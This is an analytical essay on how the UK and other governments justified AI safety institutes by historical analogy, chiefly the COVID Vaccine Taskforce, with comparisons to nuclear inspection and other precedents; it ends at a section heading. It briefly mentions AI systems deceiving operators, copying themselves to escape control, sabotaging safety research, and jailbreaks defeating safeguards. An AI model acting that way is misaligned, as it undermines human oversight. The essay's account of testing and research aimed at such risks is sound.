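# Historical Analogies Governments Used to Justify AI Safety Institutes

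## What the institutes were and why governments reached for precedents

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had such a body or something close to it by autumn 2024: these three, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. The paper describes the institute model as one of the first AI governance designs, and perhaps the first, that several governments adopted in a similar form.

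Governments set up AI safety institutes before any AI catastrophe had shown a need for them, so officials and advocates argued for them partly by citing precedents. They compared the institutes, and other bodies then under discussion, with a vaccine taskforce, nuclear inspectors, a physics laboratory, a climate panel, a standards laboratory, and the regulators of drugs and aircraft.

### From taskforce to institute

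The British institute began as a taskforce with a broader job. In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary promised start-up money for a Foundation Model Taskforce in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI systems that learn from enormous data sets. The taskforce was meant to speed up the development of British capability in these models as well as make them safe. In the government's announcement of its chair, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak stressed the taskforce's "authority and agility".

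Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Seven weeks later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced that Britain would create an AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became that institute the following week, during the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute kept the safety research, and the science and technology ministry kept the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. In the UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the ministry promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it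 still needed the money.

The American institute was much smaller. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and in 2024 it had $10 million and about a dozen staff. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

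The institutes' core work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The British founding paper listed four subjects for early tests. Testers would check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and would examine harms to society such as manipulation and bias. They would also try to break developers' safeguards and look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Not every institute did all this. In late 2024, Araujo and colleagues found substantial published evaluation work only from the British institute. The American institute had detailed plans, while Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and intended to draw on other countries' tests.

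None of the three could stop a product launch. The UK government wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions. The institutes' tests also depended on companies' pledges to give them access. Araujo and colleagues suspect that being part of the state helped the institutes get that access, since a company that refused could expect stricter rules later. They also credit the lack of regulatory power with keeping the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. But it left the institutes dependent on the firms whose products they tested, which made some analysts worry about their impartiality. The EU's AI Office is the clear exception among the seven, because it regulates the whole European AI market as well as evaluating models.

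### Three bodies under discussion

In 2023, politicians and company leaders discussed three quite different bodies, which are easy to confuse when reading that year's speeches.

The national testing institute and the international scientific report were separate projects. In the speech that announced the British institute, Sunak also proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel. The countries at Bletchley Park then agreed to a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI without recommending policies. The UK government housed the report's secretariat inside the new testing institute, which did not help people tell the two apart.

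The remaining proposal, which governments did not carry out, was a global regulator or inspectorate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency whose inspectors check civil nuclear programmes. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) cites this suggestion as an example of people already using precedents to argue for particular ways of governing AI.

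A comparison that supports one of these bodies may not support the others. The nuclear inspectorate is at most a reason to give an organization a right of entry across borders, which the British institute lacks even in its own country. The climate panel is a reason to pool what scientists already know, and a government could accept that argument in full without hiring any testers. Sunak wanted both the institute and the report, but in the same speech he declined to rush into regulation, even at home.

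### Arguments that needed no precedent

When ministers want money for a new kind of public body, they normally point to a disaster it might have prevented or a trial in which something like it worked, but Sunak had neither. He granted that the worst case, in which humanity loses control of AI, was unlikely, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had a duty to act, because the consequences would be so grave if the risks materialised and because so many of the technology's own developers had warned of them. He then gave three reasons for having the state do the testing, none of which relied on historical precedent.

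The best-known argument for the institutes is that companies should not be "marking their own homework". Sunak argued that somebody else should check AI for safety because the only people testing it were the organisations developing it, they did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and they were competing to build the best models quickest. His first premise was a little too strong, because Araujo and colleagues describe a few non-profit research groups that were building up evaluation work from late 2022. The UK government was more careful in the founding paper, saying that most tests of the leading systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. Even this version is only an argument for an independent examiner, which could be a university or an auditing firm.

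The national security argument closes some of that gap. Sunak held that only governments can properly assess such risks. The founding paper says this is because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. To test whether a chatbot gives real help to a weapon-maker, evaluators have to know what real help would look like, and states guard that knowledge closely. The argument is hard to fault for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover bias, manipulation and the other social harms that Sunak also put on the institute's list.

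For his third reason, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and he concluded that the state should first build its own ability to understand it. This explains why the institute had no regulatory powers. The same argument could justify delaying laws indefinitely, because frontier models change every few months and Sunak did not say how much understanding would be enough. A critic who wanted binding rules in 2023 could reply that legislators have often acted on partial knowledge and amended the law later.

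Together, the three reasons make a respectable case that a government should have its own testers. They don't establish whether a ministry could hire people whom AI companies were also bidding for, whether the companies would cooperate with a body that had no power over them, or whether the test results would change what anybody did. Nobody had direct evidence on these questions in 2023. Precedents were attractive because a state that had once done something similar had at least shown that it was possible.

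### How an argument from analogy works

People who argue from analogy point out that a new case shares some features with a precedent, and infer that it also has some further feature of the precedent, or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes such arguments as ampliative, meaning that the premises give the conclusion some support but do not guarantee it.

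The encyclopedia's stock example comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets. Mars, for example, is like the Earth in that it orbits the sun, turns on an axis, has moons and is subject to gravity. Since the Earth supports life, Reid thought it was not unreasonable to suppose that Mars does too. The likenesses are real, but nothing in the argument connects them with life. The philosopher Mary Hesse separated the "horizontal" relations in an analogy, which are the likenesses between the two cases, from the "vertical" ones, which connect the features within a single case. Reid had many horizontal relations but no reason to think that orbiting and spinning make a planet habitable, so more likenesses would not have strengthened his argument.

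Philosophers have never found an acceptable formal rule for telling good analogies from bad, so they rely on rough guidelines. The most important is that the similarities must be relevant to the conclusion. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) makes the related point from cognitive science that two things can be analogous without resembling each other, provided the same system of relations holds in both. Another guideline, which matters a good deal for AI policy, is that a weaker conclusion needs less support from the analogy. Some analogies are used only to show that an idea deserves consideration, and it takes a much weaker precedent to show that an idea is worth trying with £100 million than to show that it will keep us safe.

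The same check works on arguments about institutions. Suppose someone argues that international controls would hold back dangerous AI because they have held back the spread of nuclear weapons, and both technologies can do enormous harm and have civil and military uses. Those similarities explain why people would want controls, but not why nuclear controls worked. According to Vermeer, efforts to keep nuclear secrets failed, and the controls that lasted dealt with physical things that a state can watch, namely fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. Being physical and observable is therefore the justifying feature, the property of the precedent on which the argument depends. Anyone who makes the nuclear comparison has to find a counterpart to it in AI, where the end product is a computer file.

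### Justifying, designing and warning

The precedents that politicians cited may have shaped their decisions as well as justified them. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, argued that leaders use analogies to think as well as to justify policy, and that the comparisons therefore help to explain what they decide. FPRI (2016), an American foreign-policy think tank, called analogy the most common way in which policymakers use history. In its examples, the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, the Balkans influenced the response to Libya in 2011, and Libya then influenced the response to Syria.

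People cite precedents for different purposes. One is to justify a new body by arguing that it should exist because an older one did good. That argument depends on whether the feature the two bodies share produced the good result. Someone designing a body may instead borrow only part of an older one, such as its way of recruiting staff or its method of inspection. Overall likeness then matters little, as long as the part works in its new setting. A precedent can also serve as a warning, as the Baruch Plan does in much writing on AI. This American proposal of 1946 would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Writers cite it to discourage schemes that would make one country's lead in AI permanent.

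### The case for and against reasoning this way

Hatz (2025) gives the fullest defence of historical comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for work that draws on nuclear history to advise on AI, and reviewed 43 pieces. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is the newest, and Hatz suggests that the creation of the AI safety institutes may have helped prompt it.

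She acknowledges the objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, progress is fast, and experts disagree about the danger more than they did after Hiroshima. She replies that most of these objections assume the writer wants to copy a nuclear institution, when many writers have other aims. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states more exactly. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Still others recall how radical the proposals of the 1940s were, to make room for discussing bold ideas about AI. None of these uses requires a close match, and an author who finds that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI can learn from the difference.

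This is a persuasive defence of research, but it is less useful to a minister giving a speech. If a good fit supports the analogy and a bad fit yields a useful lesson, no finding could count against making the comparison, whereas a minister who says "this worked before" has made a claim that can be false. Hatz also chose only works that set out to learn something from the nuclear case and made recommendations, so authors who thought the comparison a waste of time had little chance of being among the 43. She also relays the problem that nuclear history happened only once, so even careful researchers cannot rerun it without the inspectors to see what difference they made.

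Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics. He chose these precedents mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way each is governed. The entries for genetic engineering describe the field around 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for work with recombinant DNA.

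| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No two columns match, so Vermeer's advice depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that states can monitor, something like the nuclear regime may suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most of the work to private standards groups, as they have with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, he prefers the example of the biologists, who agreed on norms among themselves with the help of trusted scientific bodies, and he treats encryption as a warning. American export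 controls on encryption probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway. American software firms lost business, and the weakened products that the rules encouraged left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

The choice of precedent therefore depends on facts about AI that were in dispute when Vermeer wrote. People who disagree about how cheap dangerous models will become will also disagree about which history is relevant, so they can't settle the argument by citing history. Vermeer concluded that AI is like all four of his examples and none of them, and he quoted the legal scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half."

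In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from the brain and the black box to electricity and the nuclear weapon, and traced how they affect policy at every stage, from which research gets funded to how judges read a statute. The American armed forces, for example, spent over a decade describing the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea and air, and that description supported the creation of a military Cyber Command. But the effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, and those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, yet most of the second group still chose law and order.

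Maas argues that comparisons with bodies such as the nuclear agency or the climate panel contain unstated assumptions. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" also suggests, perhaps without meaning to, that AI resembles fissile material and that an international agency is feasible. The analogy may miss an important trait of the technology or credit it with one it lacks, and it is hard to remove once lawmakers write it into a statute. American export rules of the 1990s set a fixed threshold for "high-performance computers" that didn't allow for computers improving.

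LawAI does not advise giving up analogies, and Maas doubts anyone could. He proposes questions to ask about them, including which features a comparison hides and what other comparison would fit the same feature equally well. The second question is awkward for advocates of a testing institute. Their wish for an outside check on what developers claim about their products fits a standards laboratory as well as it fits a drug regulator, but only the regulator can keep a product off the market.

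## The Vaccine Taskforce and the "start-up inside government"

The first precedent British ministers chose was the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that had bought the country's coronavirus vaccines. On 24 April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce and described the new unit as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". Ministers did not specify what they meant to copy, but they promised an expert chair, a mixed team of officials and industry experts, and a direct line to the Prime Minister, all of which the Vaccine Taskforce had had.

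### A taskforce for growth

In April the AI taskforce's aims were mostly economic. The government cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and a prediction that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. The taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They also wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning Britain's own AI capability, which its public services could use. The government treated safety mainly as a condition of adoption, since people and businesses would not use systems they didn't trust. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but she also gave trust and adoption as her reasons.

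The taskforce's emphasis shifted towards safety over the summer. When the UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June, it made safety research a "key focus" for the months before the autumn summit. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had earlier called for a shared laboratory for AI research. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) of 7 September, he described the Prime Minister's mission as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and no longer included growth or public-service pilots.

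In November, at one of its *Large language models* (2023) sessions, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee asked the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, about the change. He conceded that there had been one, and that the tone of the government's March white paper on AI had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He denied that the government had to choose between the two, because nobody would adopt unsafe AI. He also said that ministers were waiting for evidence on whether Britain should have a sovereign language model.

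By then people had begun to forget the taskforce's original purpose. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, wrote in the trade paper Civil Service World that the government had created the taskforce in April to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier risks. That had become the aim, but the April announcement does not mention it.

The change of purpose weakened the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce. A unit that spends public money to acquire a promising technology for Britain has much in common with one that bought vaccines, but a unit that tests other people's products for danger is closer to the medicines regulator, which decided whether anyone could use what the Vaccine Taskforce had bought. Yet in June, when the purpose was already changing, ministers repeated the comparison and made it more specific, saying the AI taskforce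 would operate with "the same agility and delegated authority".

### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a dedicated vaccine team outside the health department, and the business department set one up in April 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who built biotechnology companies, joined the team's board of outside advisers. Bingham recalled in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) that the first officials had little expertise in pharmaceuticals and no close relationships with vaccine companies. In May, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked her to take over as chair.

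She accepted on conditions that included a direct line to the Prime Minister, quick decisions, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the business and health departments were at odds, and that she had expected ministers and officials to interfere if she did not have Johnson's authority behind her. She said the direct line was "worth its weight in gold", but also that she did not have much to do with Johnson, so presumably it helped mainly because others knew she could call him.

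The government appointed Bingham to the unpaid post quickly and without an open competition. She had been at university with Johnson, and her husband was then a Treasury minister. Officials checked her financial interests thoroughly, she gave up two outside roles, and a fund managed by her firm suspended dealings in vaccine shares until a year after she left the post.

The team had to choose among about 190 vaccines in development worldwide. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how officials narrowed the field. They dropped any vaccine that could not enter clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They cut these to 23 based on the immune response each was likely to produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised. They then began detailed checks on 12, which led to negotiations with six companies.

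The taskforce put the chance that any one shortlisted vaccine would prove safe and effective at between 5% and 10%, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), so it made deals for seven. If each of *n* vaccines has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For seven vaccines, this is about 30% if *p* is 5% and about 52% if *p* is 10%. These figures may be too high, because vaccines that use the same technology may fail for the same reason, though the taskforce spread its choices over four technologies. The regulator eventually approved all seven, so either the taskforce's estimate was too low or it chose very well.

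The taskforce also paid before anyone knew which vaccines worked, so that factories could start early. By 8 December 2020 it had signed five contracts, with £914 million in upfront payments agreed before any vaccine was approved. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine, and two provided for no refund. The government also agreed to cover the companies against certain legal claims over side effects, with no limit on the cost in four of the five contracts.

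The "delegated authority" was narrower than it sounds. Bingham set the strategy but could not approve the big contracts. The Treasury raised the business department's limit for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and a new panel of senior officials considered proposals below that limit. Larger proposals, including the vaccine contracts, still went to the department's investment committee and then to a panel of four ministers. The committee now took seven to nine days instead of four weeks, but every proposal still needed a full business case.

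By early December the officials' panel had considered proposals worth £165 million, while ministers had approved contracts expected to cost £2.9 billion. So most of the money moved quickly because four ministers were willing to decide together, and little of it because anyone had delegated power.

### The auditors' verdict

The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, returned to the subject fourteen months later in *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). It reported that the Vaccine Taskforce had spent £3.3 billion by the end of October 2021, including £2.9 billion on vaccines. England had wasted about 4% of its doses, compared with the 15% to 20% that planners had assumed. The auditors judged that the vaccination programme as a whole had given value for money so far, and cited an official estimate that vaccines may have averted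 as many as 128,000 deaths by September 2021.

The National Audit Office had been more critical in 2020. It found that officials had not used a common scoring system in their detailed checks, which made it hard to compare how they had selected each vaccine. Officials replied that information arrived piecemeal and ministers had to decide as it came. The public bodies that would vaccinate people did not have regular senior representation on the taskforce's programme board until September. In June, the department appointed a senior official to answer for the taskforce's performance, but it did not agree the specifics of the job until November. It also committed £93 million to expand a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire and open it a year early, but by August it expected the factory to open only two or three months early. The factory was never needed for the pandemic response, and its board later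 decided to sell it.

It is harder to judge how much of the success came from the taskforce's structure. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, praised the taskforce and the government's readiness to pay for vaccines that might fail. But in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical research infrastructure and a regulator that adapted its procedures. The government's review cited drug companies' "huge incentives" to succeed.

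Britain secured the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine about three months before the European Union did, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine nearly four months before. The United States signed for each within three days of Britain. A unit like Bingham's may well have helped Britain to sign before its neighbours, but American officials moved about as quickly under a different system of government.

### What the AI taskforce copied

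The most visible borrowing from the Vaccine Taskforce was the choice of chair. Like Bingham, Hogarth came from venture capital and reported to the Prime Minister, though he reported jointly to the technology secretary. He too gathered a board of advisers, which included Yoshua Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Both appointments raised concerns about private interests. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and in November the chair of the Lords committee, Baroness Stowell, was still discussing with the ministry's most senior civil servant how the ministry managed such conflicts.

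A more agile body would address a complaint ministers had about their existing advisers. Ministers had recently disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside experts. Camrose told the Lords that the members' terms had ended, and that quarterly meetings kept officials busy preparing for the next one or responding to the last. A small full-time team was an obvious remedy, even without the Vaccine Taskforce as an example.

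There is less evidence of delegated authority. In September 2023 Hogarth acknowledged that his taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of the technology ministry, whose top official answered for its spending, and the Treasury applied the same controls to it as to the rest of the ministry. The Vaccine Taskforce had worked under raised spending limits and a special ministerial panel, but Hogarth mentioned neither for his own taskforce. Their absence probably made little practical difference, because the business department's ordinary limit in 2020 was £70 million per investment, and officials could have approved almost anything that a unit with £100 million would want to buy under a limit that high. But if nobody gave the AI taskforce unusual power over money, "delegated authority" meant little more than freedom to recruit and to choose a research programme.

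When ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, they left out its cleverest feature, the portfolio. Bingham had paid for seven candidate vaccines, so the programme could succeed even if several failed. The AI taskforce was one team with one approach, and Hogarth later wrote that ministers had decided to "double down on the bet they had made". He did share some of the work with outside research groups, signing up 11 as partners by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. But these partners mostly helped to build the tests, and ministers made no comparable investment in other ways of controlling the risk in case testing failed.

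### Why a vaccine is easier to judge

In June 2020, Bingham wrote seven goals for the end of the year, each with a page of measurable targets so that anyone could later check whether she had met them. The goals included securing rights to a range of vaccines that could protect the most vulnerable people by the first half of 2021. The government closed the taskforce in September 2022, after the emergency had passed, and moved its work into permanent departments.

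The AI institute's mission is much vaguer. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee, described it as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It is hard to set a target for preventing surprises, or to say when the work is finished. Donelan did not mention the Vaccine Taskforce in the letter, although she was explaining why its supposed successor should become permanent. She argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that private testers could face legal trouble for handling national-security questions. The Vaccine Taskforce had been a useful precedent for launching something quickly, but as a temporary purchasing unit it offered little support for a lasting research body.

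The Vaccine Taskforce could judge its success by an established test, the clinical trial. Researchers give a vaccine to some volunteers and not to others, count who falls ill, and send the results to a regulator that can refuse approval. An AI evaluation measures what a model did on a set of tasks, and inferring harm in the world from those results requires further argument. Hogarth accepted this in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), where he wrote that many of the risks would come from how people deploy a model and not from the model itself. The institute was still developing its evaluation methods as it used them, and it declined to certify any model as safe.

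The most important difference between the two taskforces was money. The Vaccine Taskforce was a customer with billions of pounds to spend, so it could bargain, and it won priority access to doses in four of its first five contracts. Even so, the auditors noted that some vaccine companies were slow to answer its requests for data and that a few never answered. Ministers meant the AI taskforce of April 2023 to buy AI for public services, which would have made it a customer too, though a small one. Once it turned to safety, it could offer developers only useful test results and the government's good opinion.

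The Vaccine Taskforce and the drug companies both wanted a working vaccine as soon as possible. The government's review praised senior officials for working closely with the heads of the companies. Such close ties help a buyer who needs the product, but an examiner may have to report that a product is dangerous just before its launch. Baroness Stowell asked Camrose how he avoided regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. He talked mostly about helping smaller AI companies enter the market, which is worthwhile but doesn't prevent capture.

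### A start-up under Treasury rules

Hogarth preferred to compare the taskforce to a start-up. He opened his first progress report by calling it "a start-up inside government", and he continued to use similar language afterwards. The label emphasised pace and recruitment more than the vaccine precedent did, and it appealed to the engineers he wanted to hire. He also invoked the Manhattan Project, crediting his director, Ollie Ilott, with "General Groves" energy, after the project's head. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

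Hogarth set out to build state capacity, which means a government having the staff, skill and equipment to do a task itself. He quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said of AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt was nearly right. When Hogarth arrived that June, the ministry had around 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join.

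Hogarth's progress reports contain these figures for the growth of the team:

| Date | Combined experience in frontier AI | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | over 50 years | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 years | not given |
| February 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |

The first rise, to "over 50 years of collective experience", took 11 weeks. Hogarth a little tentatively called it an order-of-magnitude increase "if this is our metric". In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), he remembered this as a promise to hold the team accountable by that number. By February 2024, he was calling the measure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) in the *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024).

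Total years of experience is an odd measure of success. Five researchers with ten years each score the same as ten with five, whether or not they work well together, and the total doesn't measure what they have found out. It also grows most easily at the beginning. It tripled between September and October 2023, then rose only 12% by January. Unlike Bingham's targets, which were for what the country would get from her taskforce, Hogarth's indicator counted what had gone into his.

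The indicator did show that a ministry could recruit people whom AI companies also wanted. Hogarth called recruiting them the hardest challenge he had faced, because pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned" and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. He hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, and then Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. In July, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving.

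The Vaccine Taskforce is perhaps most useful as a precedent on this point. By December 2020 about 80 of its 202 full-time posts had gone to people from outside the civil service, and its deputy chair had written to Bingham to volunteer. But those people came for a limited time, during an obvious emergency. Bingham herself served for about seven months. An institute meant to last for years must keep its experts while companies keep trying to hire them, and the taskforce doesn't show how to do that. The institute had some early departures. By February 2024 one research leader was returning to his university post, and a research director whom Hogarth had announced in October had agreed to work with the institute in some other way.

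Hogarth also wanted recruits to have the same resources as their counterparts at the leading companies. The taskforce helped the ministry and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on which the taskforce would be able to run larger experiments. In this respect the AI taskforce does resemble the vaccine unit, whose officials paid for factories as well as doses.

### In place of customers and bankruptcy

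Hogarth borrowed the business practice of regular reporting, writing in October 2023 that "effective start-ups send regular updates to investors". Investors who dislike an update can refuse to put in more money, and customers can go elsewhere, so a start-up that makes something nobody wants will run out of money. Taxpayers, however, can't withhold their money or go elsewhere, and the companies whose models the institute tests are not its customers in any ordinary sense.

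The institute's closest equivalent to a start-up's funding round is the requirement that it keep justifying its budget. At the Lords hearing in November 2023, Camrose put that budget at about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total. He did not say how the institute would justify the money or who would decide whether it had. If the decision falls to the ministry that launched the institute and promoted it internationally, the ministry will be reluctant to conclude that the money was wasted.

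Parliament is another check, but it learned little at that hearing. Baroness Harding asked how much of the budget had gone on staff and how much on computing. Camrose outlined what the money was for and offered to send a written breakdown. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether the institute had ethicists on its staff, Camrose did not know. One of his officials said the institute would need them for its work on harms to society, and that Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in that field, was already helping.

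Auditors can examine a programme more thoroughly than a committee can in an hour. They examined the Vaccine Taskforce while it was still buying vaccines, and again after most adults had been vaccinated. They could judge its performance because they had contracts, deliveries, wastage and deaths to count. An auditor could check just as carefully whether the AI institute had spent its money properly, but would find it much harder to judge whether its evaluations were any good. If testers miss a dangerous ability, nobody may notice until someone uses it, and if no harm follows, the reason may be either the testers' skill or luck.

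This makes the ordinary public-sector rules more important than the start-up language suggests. In place of a board of investors, the institute has an official who must answer for the money and ministers who must answer to Parliament. These checks guard against extravagance and impropriety, but they are poor at detecting weak science and they slow the work down. In May 2024 Hogarth left it to his readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

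Publication is probably a better test of the science. Hogarth listed three "products" in his May 2024 report: the institute's first published test results, the interim version of Bengio's international survey of AI risks, and Inspect. Inspect is a software library for measuring particular abilities of an AI model, which the institute released as free, open-source software. Outside researchers can examine the code and report faults. Testers don't have to use Inspect, so having them choose it over their own tools is the closest the institute can come to winning a customer.

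### Access by consent

In June 2023 the leading developers promised the taskforce "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. At the end of October Hogarth was still working with the companies to secure it. During the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release.

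Going from promise to practice in eight months is fast. One of Camrose's officials argued that the voluntary approach let the institute start work immediately, while legislation would have taken much longer. Camrose added that the approach won the industry's cooperation, and he shared Sunak's preference for learning before legislating. These were fair points in 2023, when no government knew much about what a useful test would look like.

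The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that otherwise its refusal would be evidence that the government should regulate, and quickly. Beyond existing rules, the only sanction was therefore the threat of a new law, which works only while companies believe it. No Chinese company had signed an agreement with Britain, and apart from the French company Mistral AI the signatories were mostly American, so a political change in Washington could influence them more than anything a British minister said.

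Dependence on companies' goodwill may also affect how the testers behave. A company that dislikes a report could give the institute less time with its next model, or a more limited version of it, without openly breaking any promise. An institute that knows this has a reason to phrase its findings gently or share them only with the company. This could happen without bad faith, though Hogarth's reports show no sign that it did. A statutory right of access would remove the temptation. The Vaccine Taskforce offers no guidance on this problem because it could buy from another supplier.

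For its first published results, the institute tested language models in April 2024 that were already public, which anyone with the skill could have done without special access. Its researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its own safety rules, defeated the safeguards. Such tests avoid the problem of consent, but they come too late to influence the release. Hogarth also mentioned a test of one frontier model before its deployment and promised to share more about such work later.

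### Output up to 2026

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. In late 2023 the models the institute tested could complete only 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by the time of the report the figure was 50%. During 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks designed for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also found that companies' safeguards were improving but that jailbreaks could still get round them.

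This is the kind of knowledge that Sunak said the state lacked in 2023. No single developer could easily supply it, because it compares models from competing companies over time. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, the results are aggregated and the models include some open-source ones. Testers can examine open-source models without permission, so the total of 30 is weaker evidence of companies' cooperation than it looks. The total also does not show how many models the institute saw before their release.

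By spring 2026 the AI Security Institute was also publishing findings about named models. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. Other researchers at the institute were studying whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards. Such collaboration probably improves the tests, but it also brings the institute still closer to a company in the industry it examines.

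Other governments may find the arrangement hard to copy. The American institute's 2024 budget was a small fraction of what Britain had promised its own. Companies that let one government test an unreleased model may also be less willing to do so for twenty. In May 2024 Hogarth proposed that the institutes form a network and divide the work, partly to make it simpler for companies to deal with so many countries. Under that plan, most governments would not need a start-up of their own, but they would have to trust other institutes' tests.

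## Sputnik, Bletchley Park and the Manhattan Project

Ministers launching the permanent institute in November 2023 took their comparisons from the Second World War and the Cold War instead of the pandemic. In her foreword to the founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted two wartime codebreakers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Hogarth had earlier made a similar reference to "General Groves" energy. Only the Sputnik reference amounts to an argument for having an institute.

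### What Sputnik set off

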